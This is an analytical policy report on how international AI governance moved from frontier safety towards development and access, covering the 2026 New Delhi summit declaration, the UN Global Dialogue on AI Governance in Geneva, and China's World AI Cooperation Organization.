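The second promise could improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developers rarely test. But neither promise requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. The new commitments did not cancel those made in Seoul, but the summit collected them when it could have checked progress on the old ones. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, companies should report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary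 reporting scheme that began in the G7.

### Counting paragraphs on safety and access

Singh and colleagues counted references to safety in the four main declarations and found 15 in Bletchley's, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Their totals seem to include the word "safe". The word "safety" alone appears 12 times in the Bletchley Declaration and 8 times in Seoul's.

These totals show that safety faded, but they don't show whether development took its place. The next table compares the two subjects in the texts that the United States endorsed, so it leaves out Paris. A paragraph counts for safety if it contains "risk", "safe", "safety" or "testing". It counts for access if it contains "access", "growth" or "inclusive", or a close variant such as "accessible" or "inclusivity". A paragraph can count for both.

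| Text | Paragraphs | With a safety word | With an access word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 19 | 0 | 7 |

The texts agreed by ministers in Seoul and governments in New Delhi have the same number of paragraphs, and seven paragraphs in each mention access, growth or inclusion. The Seoul text also has 15 paragraphs that mention safety, so the development language did not displace safety simply by taking up space.

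This method is weak because it counts words without considering how central they are to a paragraph. One paragraph in the ministerial statement counts as a safety paragraph only because it mentions safe systems and data protection in a passage on innovation, and another only because it mentions the safety of employees. In the New Delhi declaration, the method misses both paragraphs on secure and trusted AI, as well as several on skills, science and adoption that are clearly about development. When the declaration's paragraphs are sorted by subject, development does look as if it has displaced safety, with two paragraphs on security and trust and more than a dozen on spreading AI.

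### What moved the series away from safety

The timing suggests that the United States was responsible for the shift. Until 2024, American officials had signed every text on frontier safety. The new administration took office in January 2025, and the summit series changed direction three weeks later in Paris, under a European host. India may have had some influence on the agenda as co-host, but the reported demands to remove references to existential risk came from Washington.

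India also had to write a text that the United States would sign. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Dawn reported. The United States still endorsed the declaration, which Brookings reads as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal institutions.

DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) concludes that outside pressure appears to have softened parts of the summit declaration, but does not name the country responsible. Any such pressure came early, because a revised draft dated 10 February, about a week before the summit opened, is almost identical to the final version. That draft, included in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already lacks the word "safety" and refers to a "Trusted AI Commons". India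 released the declaration a day late to gather more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), but hardly changed the wording.

The declaration omits some of the usual language of development as well as safety. It never uses the word "inclusive", although inclusion was a main theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. It does not mention the SDGs, which governments had cited at both Bletchley and Seoul. Nor does it mention the UN's new scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue, which DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls a striking omission. A host that simply wanted to replace safety with development would have had little reason to cut any of these references, but they resemble what the United States had reportedly objected to in Paris. The match is imperfect, because the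 declaration still has a section on AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources.

In the Trusted AI Commons, a framework that the United States did not endorse, India and 21 other countries kept red-teaming and auditing under a milder name.

India still bears some of the responsibility. Before the summit, an Indian speaker at an event recorded in the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI* praised the earlier meetings' work on safety but said the hosts now wanted to move "from commitments to outcomes". The Atlantic Council pointed out that the agenda left out India's own AI safety institute, although the government was supporting thirteen safety projects. According to Singh and colleagues, India did not push for safety in the declaration.

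India also had industrial reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington. On 20 February, the day the declaration was due, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. The two governments also issued a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" (News On AIR, *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone*, 2026). *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) describes the alliance as a stark example of countries in the Global South offering their resources, land and populations to help companies expand AI.

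Company influence is harder to trace. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes every summit as a struggle between the aims of the host and those of the industry. After New Delhi, co-author Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the agenda "AI-industry approved" and took America's signature as proof. Companies had reason to prefer promises about usage data to limits on their models, but the same companies had accepted such limits in Seoul. The agenda could also have suited the industry without coming from it.

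The change in American policy is the best single explanation, since it fits the timing, the missing words and the terms of the US signature. Later events support it. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US State Department named nearly three dozen countries that had joined a new AI declaration under Pax Silica, which favoured growth policies over strict regulation. The development agenda probably made the change easier by giving every government something agreeable to discuss instead. Even Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi text.

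### Is access a question of governance?

The organisers' supporters reject the idea that India swapped governance for development. Singh and colleagues argue that control over AI's basic resources is a form of power. A few companies and countries own most of the computing power, data and models, so they decide which languages work well, what the systems cost and who can study them. A government without these resources has to accept the rules and products others offer. On this view, rules that only limit dangerous models could leave control of the technology with the countries that already have it.

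African researchers make a related case on safety grounds. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, which would need computing power, data in local languages and trained staff. These are much the same things that the New Delhi charter calls access.

The early summits lend some support to this argument. The ten rich countries that joined the testing group at Bletchley were the same ten whose leaders signed the Seoul Declaration. Kenya and Nigeria joined the ministers' statement warning of severe risks, but they were not in the group that planned to test for those risks.

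Access to AI does not, however, give a country much influence over how companies in California or Beijing build it. A Kenyan ministry with good benchmarks can improve near-term safety by turning down a biased hiring tool, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model that helps criminals break into the ministry's computers. The organisers' argument therefore works better for systems that a country buys than for frontier models that it may never use.

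India made the same distinction in practice. On 10 February, when the draft declaration already lacked the word "safety", it announced rules that give online platforms three hours to take down deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After talks with French President Emmanuel Macron, Modi's government also appeared ready to restrict children's use of social media. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's products, includes an entry on AI and child safety. The government was willing to use binding rules against harms its citizens already faced, while keeping frontier risk out of a non-binding international text.

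### What frontier safety lost

Many people who work on frontier safety attended the New Delhi summit. DGA Group reports that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but hardly at all in the public discussions among political and business leaders. One side event, described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, was about how smaller powers could shape AI safety by pooling resources and using the size of their markets. That subject would have been useful in the main hall, because many of those powers' leaders were present.

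Critics complain that the summits were the only regular meetings where heads of government, including those of the leading AI powers, met to discuss frontier risk. Such meetings give governments deadlines. In Seoul, for example, ministers from 27 countries planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained none, and DGA Group found that, apart from the Trusted AI Commons, the New Delhi summit made no concrete progress on the standards and evaluations discussed at earlier summits. Once frontier risk left the leaders' agenda, nobody had to explain what had happened to the thresholds.

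Some of the work has continued elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues still publish their scientific review, and the renamed institutes in Britain and the United States still test models. DGA Group expects much of the effort to move to bodies such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose second meeting, in Paris in February 2026, was expected to draw at least 1,000 people. Its board includes Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, whereas few Chinese participants came to New Delhi. The association can keep Chinese and Western researchers talking, but it cannot make commitments for governments.

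The summits were also weaker than the complaint implies. Bletchley's declaration was not binding, and DFRLab points out that none of the earlier meetings aimed to produce binding standards. Frontier safety lost political attention and a timetable, which had already helped to create the safety institutes and persuade sixteen companies to make public promises.

### After the summit

The products of the New Delhi summit depend on people maintaining them. One of them, the Global AI Impact Commons, is an online collection of AI projects in fields such as farming, health and education that opened at the summit. Each entry lists a project's results, partners and needs in a standard format, so officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy the project. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts have begun to pilot because they share India's common law tradition.

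In their April 2026 collection, Singh and colleagues warn that the site could become an unreliable archive without steady funding and staff to check its entries. They also want it to include failures. A health minister who reads only success stories would not learn from a disappointing trial like the one in Kano.

The Trusted AI Commons had a slower start. At the end of February it had endorsements, a design and a planned secretariat, but it had not yet opened to the public, so governments could not download its tests.

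Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in technology, planned a session with the Swiss government to review New Delhi and prepare for Geneva. Alanoca and Okolo report that campaigners want the Swiss to correct the course of the series, after complaints that companies had captured the New Delhi summit and that organisers had physically kept civil society out.

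Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland propose an international centre to audit AI models, like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries share because none could easily afford it alone. Testing AI is also expensive, and is done mostly by large companies and a few state institutes. Developing countries could use such a centre to check the AI products they buy. If it could also examine frontier models before release, they would join in the testing that ten rich countries reserved for themselves at Bletchley.

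The centre would need access to the companies' models, and most of those companies are American. The US government has opposed any international body with authority over AI, though it has accepted voluntary projects. The Swiss might therefore get a centre that developers use voluntarily. Developing countries could give companies a reason to use it by agreeing to buy only models that the centre had tested.

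## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum that every government can attend without a host's invitation, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The New Delhi declaration did not mention it. The consultations before the meeting produced the best single piece of evidence on how governments weigh development against safety, although that evidence is weaker than it first looks.

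### From an American resolution to a UN forum

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Its title linked "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to "sustainable development", so American diplomats were then presenting safety and development as supporting each other. The resolution was not binding and did not cover military uses. In July 2024 members adopted a second resolution, led by China, on capacity-building.

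That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They also asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to fund AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions.

Resolution 79/325 created both bodies. Governments adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's official page for the forum, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution ties AI governance to the SDGs and the digital divide, and lists seven subjects for discussion. The first is safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the second is gaps in capacity. The other five are AI's social and economic implications, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software, data and models.

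Like the American resolution, the Dialogue excludes military uses. This probably made consensus easier, but military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to separate, since a model that finds flaws in a power company's software could help an army as much as a criminal gang. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, despite this exclusion, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the opening session to renew a call for controls on autonomous weapons.

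The United States had supplied much of the language on safety and development that the Dialogue was supposed to discuss, but its policy changed before the UN formally launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the United States came out against the Dialogue at the Security Council the day before the launch.

### The scientific panel's first report

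The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the UN selected from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers a much wider range of topics than that report, including jobs, human rights, culture and the safety of children.

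In its preliminary report, published a week before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to Tanner's team, the panel found that the capacity of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to do software work doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that pace holds, their capacity will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the Dialogue's first and second sessions.

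This creates a problem for any forum that meets once a year. The panel argued that policymakers need scientific evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Existing rules are also weak. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and concentrated at the company level.

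On development, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. It attributed the AI divide to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, including their skilled staff and public institutions, as well as in their access to the technology.

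The panel made no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs thought these would politicise its evidence. This protects the panel's standing with governments that disagree, but it also lets a government praise the science without accepting any duty that might follow from it. Bengio spoke more bluntly in a UN News interview before the meeting, reprinted in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). He said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

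In the same set of interviews, Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, described a different fear. He said developing countries worry that AI is moving so fast that if they fall behind, they may never catch up.

### How to read 1,500 submissions

Between January and July 2026 the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the official announcement, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability, human oversight and AI's social and economic implications also ranked high.

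The consultation form let respondents select up to four of the seven subjects in resolution 79/325, which is a narrower question than whether governments care more about development than safety. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reproduces the form in full in its submission. Respondents did not have to rank their choices, so a subject presumably came "first" in a group if more of its members selected it than any other.

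An example with invented figures shows how much this can hide:

| Group | Replies | Ticked capacity-building | Ticked safety | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 60 | 54 (90%) | 51 (85%) | Capacity-building |
| Civil society | 500 | 250 (50%) | 400 (80%) | Safety |

In this example, governments put capacity-building first, yet a larger share of governments than of civil society groups chose safety. ITU's announcement gives the order but not the percentages, so it does not rule out a result like this one. It also does not include the number of governments that replied or separate rich ones from poor ones.

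The form also made it hard to express a preference for access alone. Only two of the seven boxes, capacity-building and open-source technology, are mainly about access, so anyone who used all four ticks had to choose at least two other subjects. People concerned about harm could spread their ticks over three boxes (safety, human rights, and transparency and oversight), which may have lowered the score of each.

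The question's wording also matters, because it was about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The OECD said its selection reflected what it could contribute. A government with no frontier developer could reasonably have answered in the same way, choosing capacity-building because its ministries can act on training and data centres. That choice would reveal little about how worried it is by models built abroad.

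"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was also a single box. Groups worried about deepfakes or loss of control would both have ticked it, so the ranking cannot separate near-term safety from frontier safety.

Despite those limits, the ranking is decent evidence of where governments want to put their effort, though it doesn't show that they would resist safety rules. Every group answered the same questions, and the governments' ranking differed from nearly every other group's. That difference fits the emphasis on development that Iluobe and Selvan found in African strategies.

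The submissions also weaken the idea that safety is mainly a concern of rich countries. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. If most groups outside government put safety first, many of those groups were probably in the Global South. The difference over safety may be as much between governments and civil society in their own countries as between North and South.

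### Two days at Palexpo

By the UN's count, delegations from 163 of its 193 members came to the Palexpo conference centre. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also gives 163 countries, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Both country counts are several times the 28 that signed the declaration at Bletchley Park.

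The United States, China and the EU emphasized different things. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. A working-level official cannot commit a government to much, but Aneja and Gupta overstate the case when they write of America's "absence". Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reported that Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for a focus on capacity-building. For the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

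*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reviews the national statements. It reports that the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements from Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all based their positions on human rights law. Since Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and Japan is a rich democracy, the split does not follow the usual North-South divide.

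The statements also contained very little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI and the ability to set conditions on that access. The scholars think this is where the UN could obtain commitments. The ability to set conditions matters for safety because a country that has it can refuse a system that fails its tests.

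One developing country did bring a proposal that included safety. Chatham House reports that Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, and explains that governments could achieve it by agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reporting, and methods for evaluating AI in several languages. These measures would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but if regulators in San José and Nairobi recorded failures of the same medical chatbot in the same format, each could learn from the other's cases. Costa Rica offered the idea without asking for a benefit in exchange, which makes it a small example of mutual support.

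### The place of safety in the programme

The organisers grouped the seven subjects into four themes and gave each theme its own session, co-chaired by a government and someone from outside government. The themes were formally equal, but safety, which is first in resolution 79/325, came third in Geneva, after sessions on AI's opportunities and on bridging AI divides. It also shared its session with the compatibility of national rules.

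The plenary meetings leaned further towards benefits. Governments and others gave their general statements under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists three hours for these statements on the first day, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing sessions, lists another hour and a half on the second. The scientific panel had one hour to present its report. The titles show only how the organisers framed the discussion, since a minister could still talk about loss of control in a session on benefits.

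The sessions on opportunities and on AI divides, the two closest to developing countries' stated priorities, ran at the same time on Monday afternoon, so a one-person delegation could attend only one of them.

Safety fared worse in the written result. The co-chairs, Tammsaar and Egriselda López of El Salvador, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. In it they identified four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. Set against the four themes, they look like this:

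| Theme in Geneva | What the co-chairs listed as emerging agreement |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for sustainable development, if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, so investment, partnerships and access are essential |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatibility of rules | International cooperation on "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
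| Human rights; transparency and human oversight | Respect for human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms |

The four points include almost all of the two development themes, but only the part of the safety theme about compatible rules. They do not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "secure", and they leave out transparency and human oversight. They also omit the panel's main warning, that AI capability is growing faster than the ability to control it, although Aneja and Gupta report that the conversations in Geneva had acknowledged this gap.

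Governments do not agree on frontier safety, and the co-chairs could fairly cite this as the reason for leaving it off their list of points of agreement. But national statements were also divided on human rights, which the list included. Child protection probably explains part of why the two issues were treated differently. Voters everywhere recognise harm to children as a near-term problem, no major power's strategy depends on opposing child protection, and Guterres had proposed a child safety pledge at the opening.

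The omission of frontier safety from the agreed points looks more like displacement than anything in the summit texts before 2025, since the topic was in both the mandate and the science. But development language may not have caused the omission, because American opposition to UN authority over AI and the rule of thumb that a summary should offend nobody would have produced much the same text.

The summary improves on the usual development framing in one way, by calling for "capacity, not access alone". CADE reads this as the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, which would include regulators able to test what they buy. The results from Kano's clinics, where access to a capable model did little good, also suggest that access alone is not enough.

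### A fund for AI capacity

Ahead of the Geneva dialogue, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*.

Three billion dollars is a large sum for a UN programme but small by the standards of AI spending. It comes to about 44 cents for each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The five American companies whose capital spending the World Bank reports would together spend that much in less than a day and a half. Divided equally among the Group of 77's 134 members, it would give each about 22 million dollars, enough to train many officials but not to build a large data centre.

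The money would have to come from voluntary contributions. In their four points, the co-chairs call for "sustained investment" but name no fund, sum or donor. That will disappoint the South Centre (2026), a research organisation set up by developing countries. It told the Dialogue that governments now need to keep their promises, "backed by financing & measurable progress". Developing countries have long made the same complaint about peaceful nuclear technology.

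The United States is unlikely to donate to a training fund, given its hostility to the UN's role, though it could oppose a UN forum without opposing such a fund. It prefers to spend through its own alliances. Tanner and colleagues describe a US call in July for projects under Pax Silica, with three grants of $1 million to $50 million. The planned project would speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports.

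None of the fund's four purposes is safety. "Skills" could cover training auditors, and an "inclusive ecosystem" might include a regulator, but the list requires neither. Countries would not have to accept a safety duty to receive money, so the fund is not an exchange like the nuclear bargain. Dennis and colleagues consider money the safest benefit to share, but it carries more risk if the fund spends it on computing power.

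The fund would be more useful for safety if donors reserved 5 per cent of it for evaluation. Developing countries would then have 150 million dollars for work such as the joint clinical trials and African-language tests that researchers have already proposed. Without such a reserve, donors would repeat Peru's mistake of paying for equipment first and finding out later whether it helped.

### Is a forum without powers worth having?

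The case for the Dialogue begins with a 2024 UN estimate that about a hundred countries belonged to none of the main AI governance initiatives. ITU argues that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy experts, some of whom saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence global AI governance.

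A seat at the Dialogue does not give a country much influence by itself. The OECD told the organisers that meaningful participation requires the knowledge and capacity to take part, which is a good argument for addressing capacity-building early. A ministry cannot say much about how model evaluations should work if no one there understands them. If governments ranked capacity-building first for that reason, their choice supports safety in the long run, but we cannot tell from the ranking how many did.

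Critics start from the fact that nobody in Geneva accepted any obligations. Aneja and Gupta point out that researchers had documented many of the harms under discussion long before the dialogue, and that the UN has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. Finlay (2026) likewise argues in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosure and red lines, and they suggest tools that a country could use without waiting for the United States, such as government procurement standards.

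They also object to what they call "techno-developmentalism", the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself. They think it stops delegates from asking who profits and whether AI projects achieve anything. The record of laptops in Peru supports this concern. The stronger results from Mindspark and tuberculosis screening suggest that the assumption is sometimes right, but someone has to check when it is, and the Geneva programme had no session devoted to this.

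The agenda was also crowded, with all seven subjects covered in two days. Yet participants at a February 2026 meeting had agreed that AI diplomacy must be "selective and phased", according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty as universal participation, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pulls any agreement towards the minimum that every country will accept.

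Chatham House acknowledges that the Dialogue cannot impose anything on the United States or China, the countries that matter most for frontier safety. Chatham House expects more from the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a closing session that shares its name with a plan to link existing initiatives so that smaller groups of countries can agree on shared methods. Shared methods would help governments compare the products they are offered, but would not slow frontier developers.

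The General Assembly has so far approved only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It will be held alongside a UN forum on technology for the SDGs, which may shift the agenda further towards development. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. South Korea's ambassador could now put the thresholds for severe risk, unfinished since the Seoul summit, to all 193 UN member states, most of which had no part in the earlier work on them.

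## China's offer of AI capacity-building

Nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, António Guterres was in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The forum is the latest part of an offer to developing countries that China has built up since 2023. Its founders put capacity-building first and assure members that joining will not hold back their AI industries.

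### From a Beijing speech to a UN resolution

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The initiative's opening gives development and security equal weight (reproduced in Government of China, *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme*, 2025).

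Chinese diplomats have relied on the initiative's main arguments ever since. They say every country has a right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. They treat technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", their usual term for American sanctions and export controls, as the obstacle to that right. They describe safety as a duty that all countries share, including the duty to keep AI under human control.

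On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors, compared with over 120 for the American resolution in March. China's resolution calls for richer countries to help poorer ones and for poorer ones to help each other. It also asks for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that a diplomat could use to argue against export controls without naming them.

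The number of co-sponsors is good evidence that governments want help with AI, but weak evidence that they want China to lead. The resolution is not binding, so governments risked little by backing it, and the United States supported it too.

China followed with a capacity-building plan in September 2024, and that December it and Zambia set up a "group of friends" at the UN. In September 2025, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic group, welcomed both, as GMT8 Press (2025) reported. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine countries as supporting that statement, but not India, the organization's tenth member. All nine had joined WAICO by the end of July 2026, and India had not.

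Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside a Global AI Governance Action Plan. He warned delegates of an AI "monopoly", and China's offer included training, research partnerships and shared open models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

### What WAICO's members agreed

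WAICO is an independent organisation of governments that promises to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system. Eight more countries soon joined the original 29. They include Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam, whose representatives signed on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

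SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the resulting 37 members:

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

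A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that the countries that have joined cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though China alone accounts for 1.4 billion of the people. No G7 country has joined, and neither has Nigeria.

WAICO's Council makes its decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), written for China's state news agency, lists three priorities that WAICO's members have given it. The first is capacity-building through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and the third is to support the UN's work on AI and the SDGs.

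Safety is not one of these priorities, though the founding agreement mentions it. According to SESEC's summary, WAICO's aims include mitigating risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Sun and Zhou add that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That wording leaves room for necessary constraints if someone proposes them.

They might do so through technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body with six member states in WAICO, lists harmonising standards among WAICO's main functions. A shared standard could specify how to test a medical chatbot before a clinic uses it, or it could cover only file formats.

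In a comment for *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the researcher Veronika Blablová writes that little is known about WAICO's funding or specific projects. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to ratify of the 38 founding members at the time, and that WAICO was not yet fully operational.

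### Announcements and results

The parts of China's offer are at very different stages:

| Offer | Latest reported stage | What would show that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | People around the world use them | Better learning, health or income than with other tools |
| Training | Xi promised 5,000 places over five years | Officials who can build or test systems they could not before |
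| UN-backed network of AI centres | Nearly 30 centres in 19 countries have joined | Shared research or tools that ministries use |
| Regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system | Xi announced them | Earlier warnings and fewer deaths |
| WAICO projects | Members have agreed on priorities | Budgets, completed projects and independent evaluations |

Xi made the training pledge in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It amounts to 1,000 places a year. If they all went to the other 36 countries on SESEC's list, each would get about 28, enough to staff a small AI office if the trainees stayed in government. The pledge is for developing countries in general, so the real number per country would probably be lower. The content of the courses will matter more than the number of places. Most teachers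 in Peru's laptop schools attended a 40-hour course, but their pupils still learned no more than pupils in schools without the laptops.

Blablová describes WAICO as mostly "an institutionalized container" for work that China already does with individual countries. If so, an evaluator would have to leave out any seminar that China would have held anyway, because WAICO could report hundreds of trained officials even if it had not increased the number trained.

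**Open-weight models are the part of China's offer that countries can already use.** Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero writes that recent Chinese models approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western list prices. She doubts that companies can keep this up, because they cannot charge much for something people can download free. If they stopped, a ministry would keep any model it had downloaded but might not get a newer one.

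A downloaded model is also of limited use without chips to run it. Mills cites an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have a combined total of fewer than 1,000 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI). WAICO's published priorities include access to "technologies and services" but specify no amount of computing power. Many ministries would therefore have to rent computing power, often from a foreign company, and would lose some of the independence that an open model seems to offer.

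China has also helped to build a UN network of AI capacity-building centres. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that more than 20 countries had nominated centres, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Fudan University's announcement of the network's launch in Geneva, *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, gives the number as 19. Institutions from Germany and India signed up, as did the African Union. Fudan's centre in Shanghai planned the interim secretariat and drafted operating rules. This gives China influence over training in countries that have stayed out of WAICO, though the network's other members can still change those rules.

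### Where China does write about frontier safety

Chinese officials cover frontier risks in some detail at home. The national *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024, revised 2025) lists loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. The 2025 action plan, written for other governments, proposes sharing information about threats and creating a system to test and evaluate risks. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi promised laws and standards to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review.

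China offers access to AI without requiring safety commitments in return. A country can download a Chinese model or send officials on a course without agreeing to test anything. Still, the development offer has not clearly displaced safety, since safety language has stayed in the texts while the offer has grown.

Blablová observes that WAICO treats the spread of AI capabilities as a form of safety in itself, a way to prevent a "new historical injustice". This view has some merit in cybersecurity, where a tax authority without AI tools may struggle against attackers who have them. But giving more countries capable models does not establish whether those models are safe to release.

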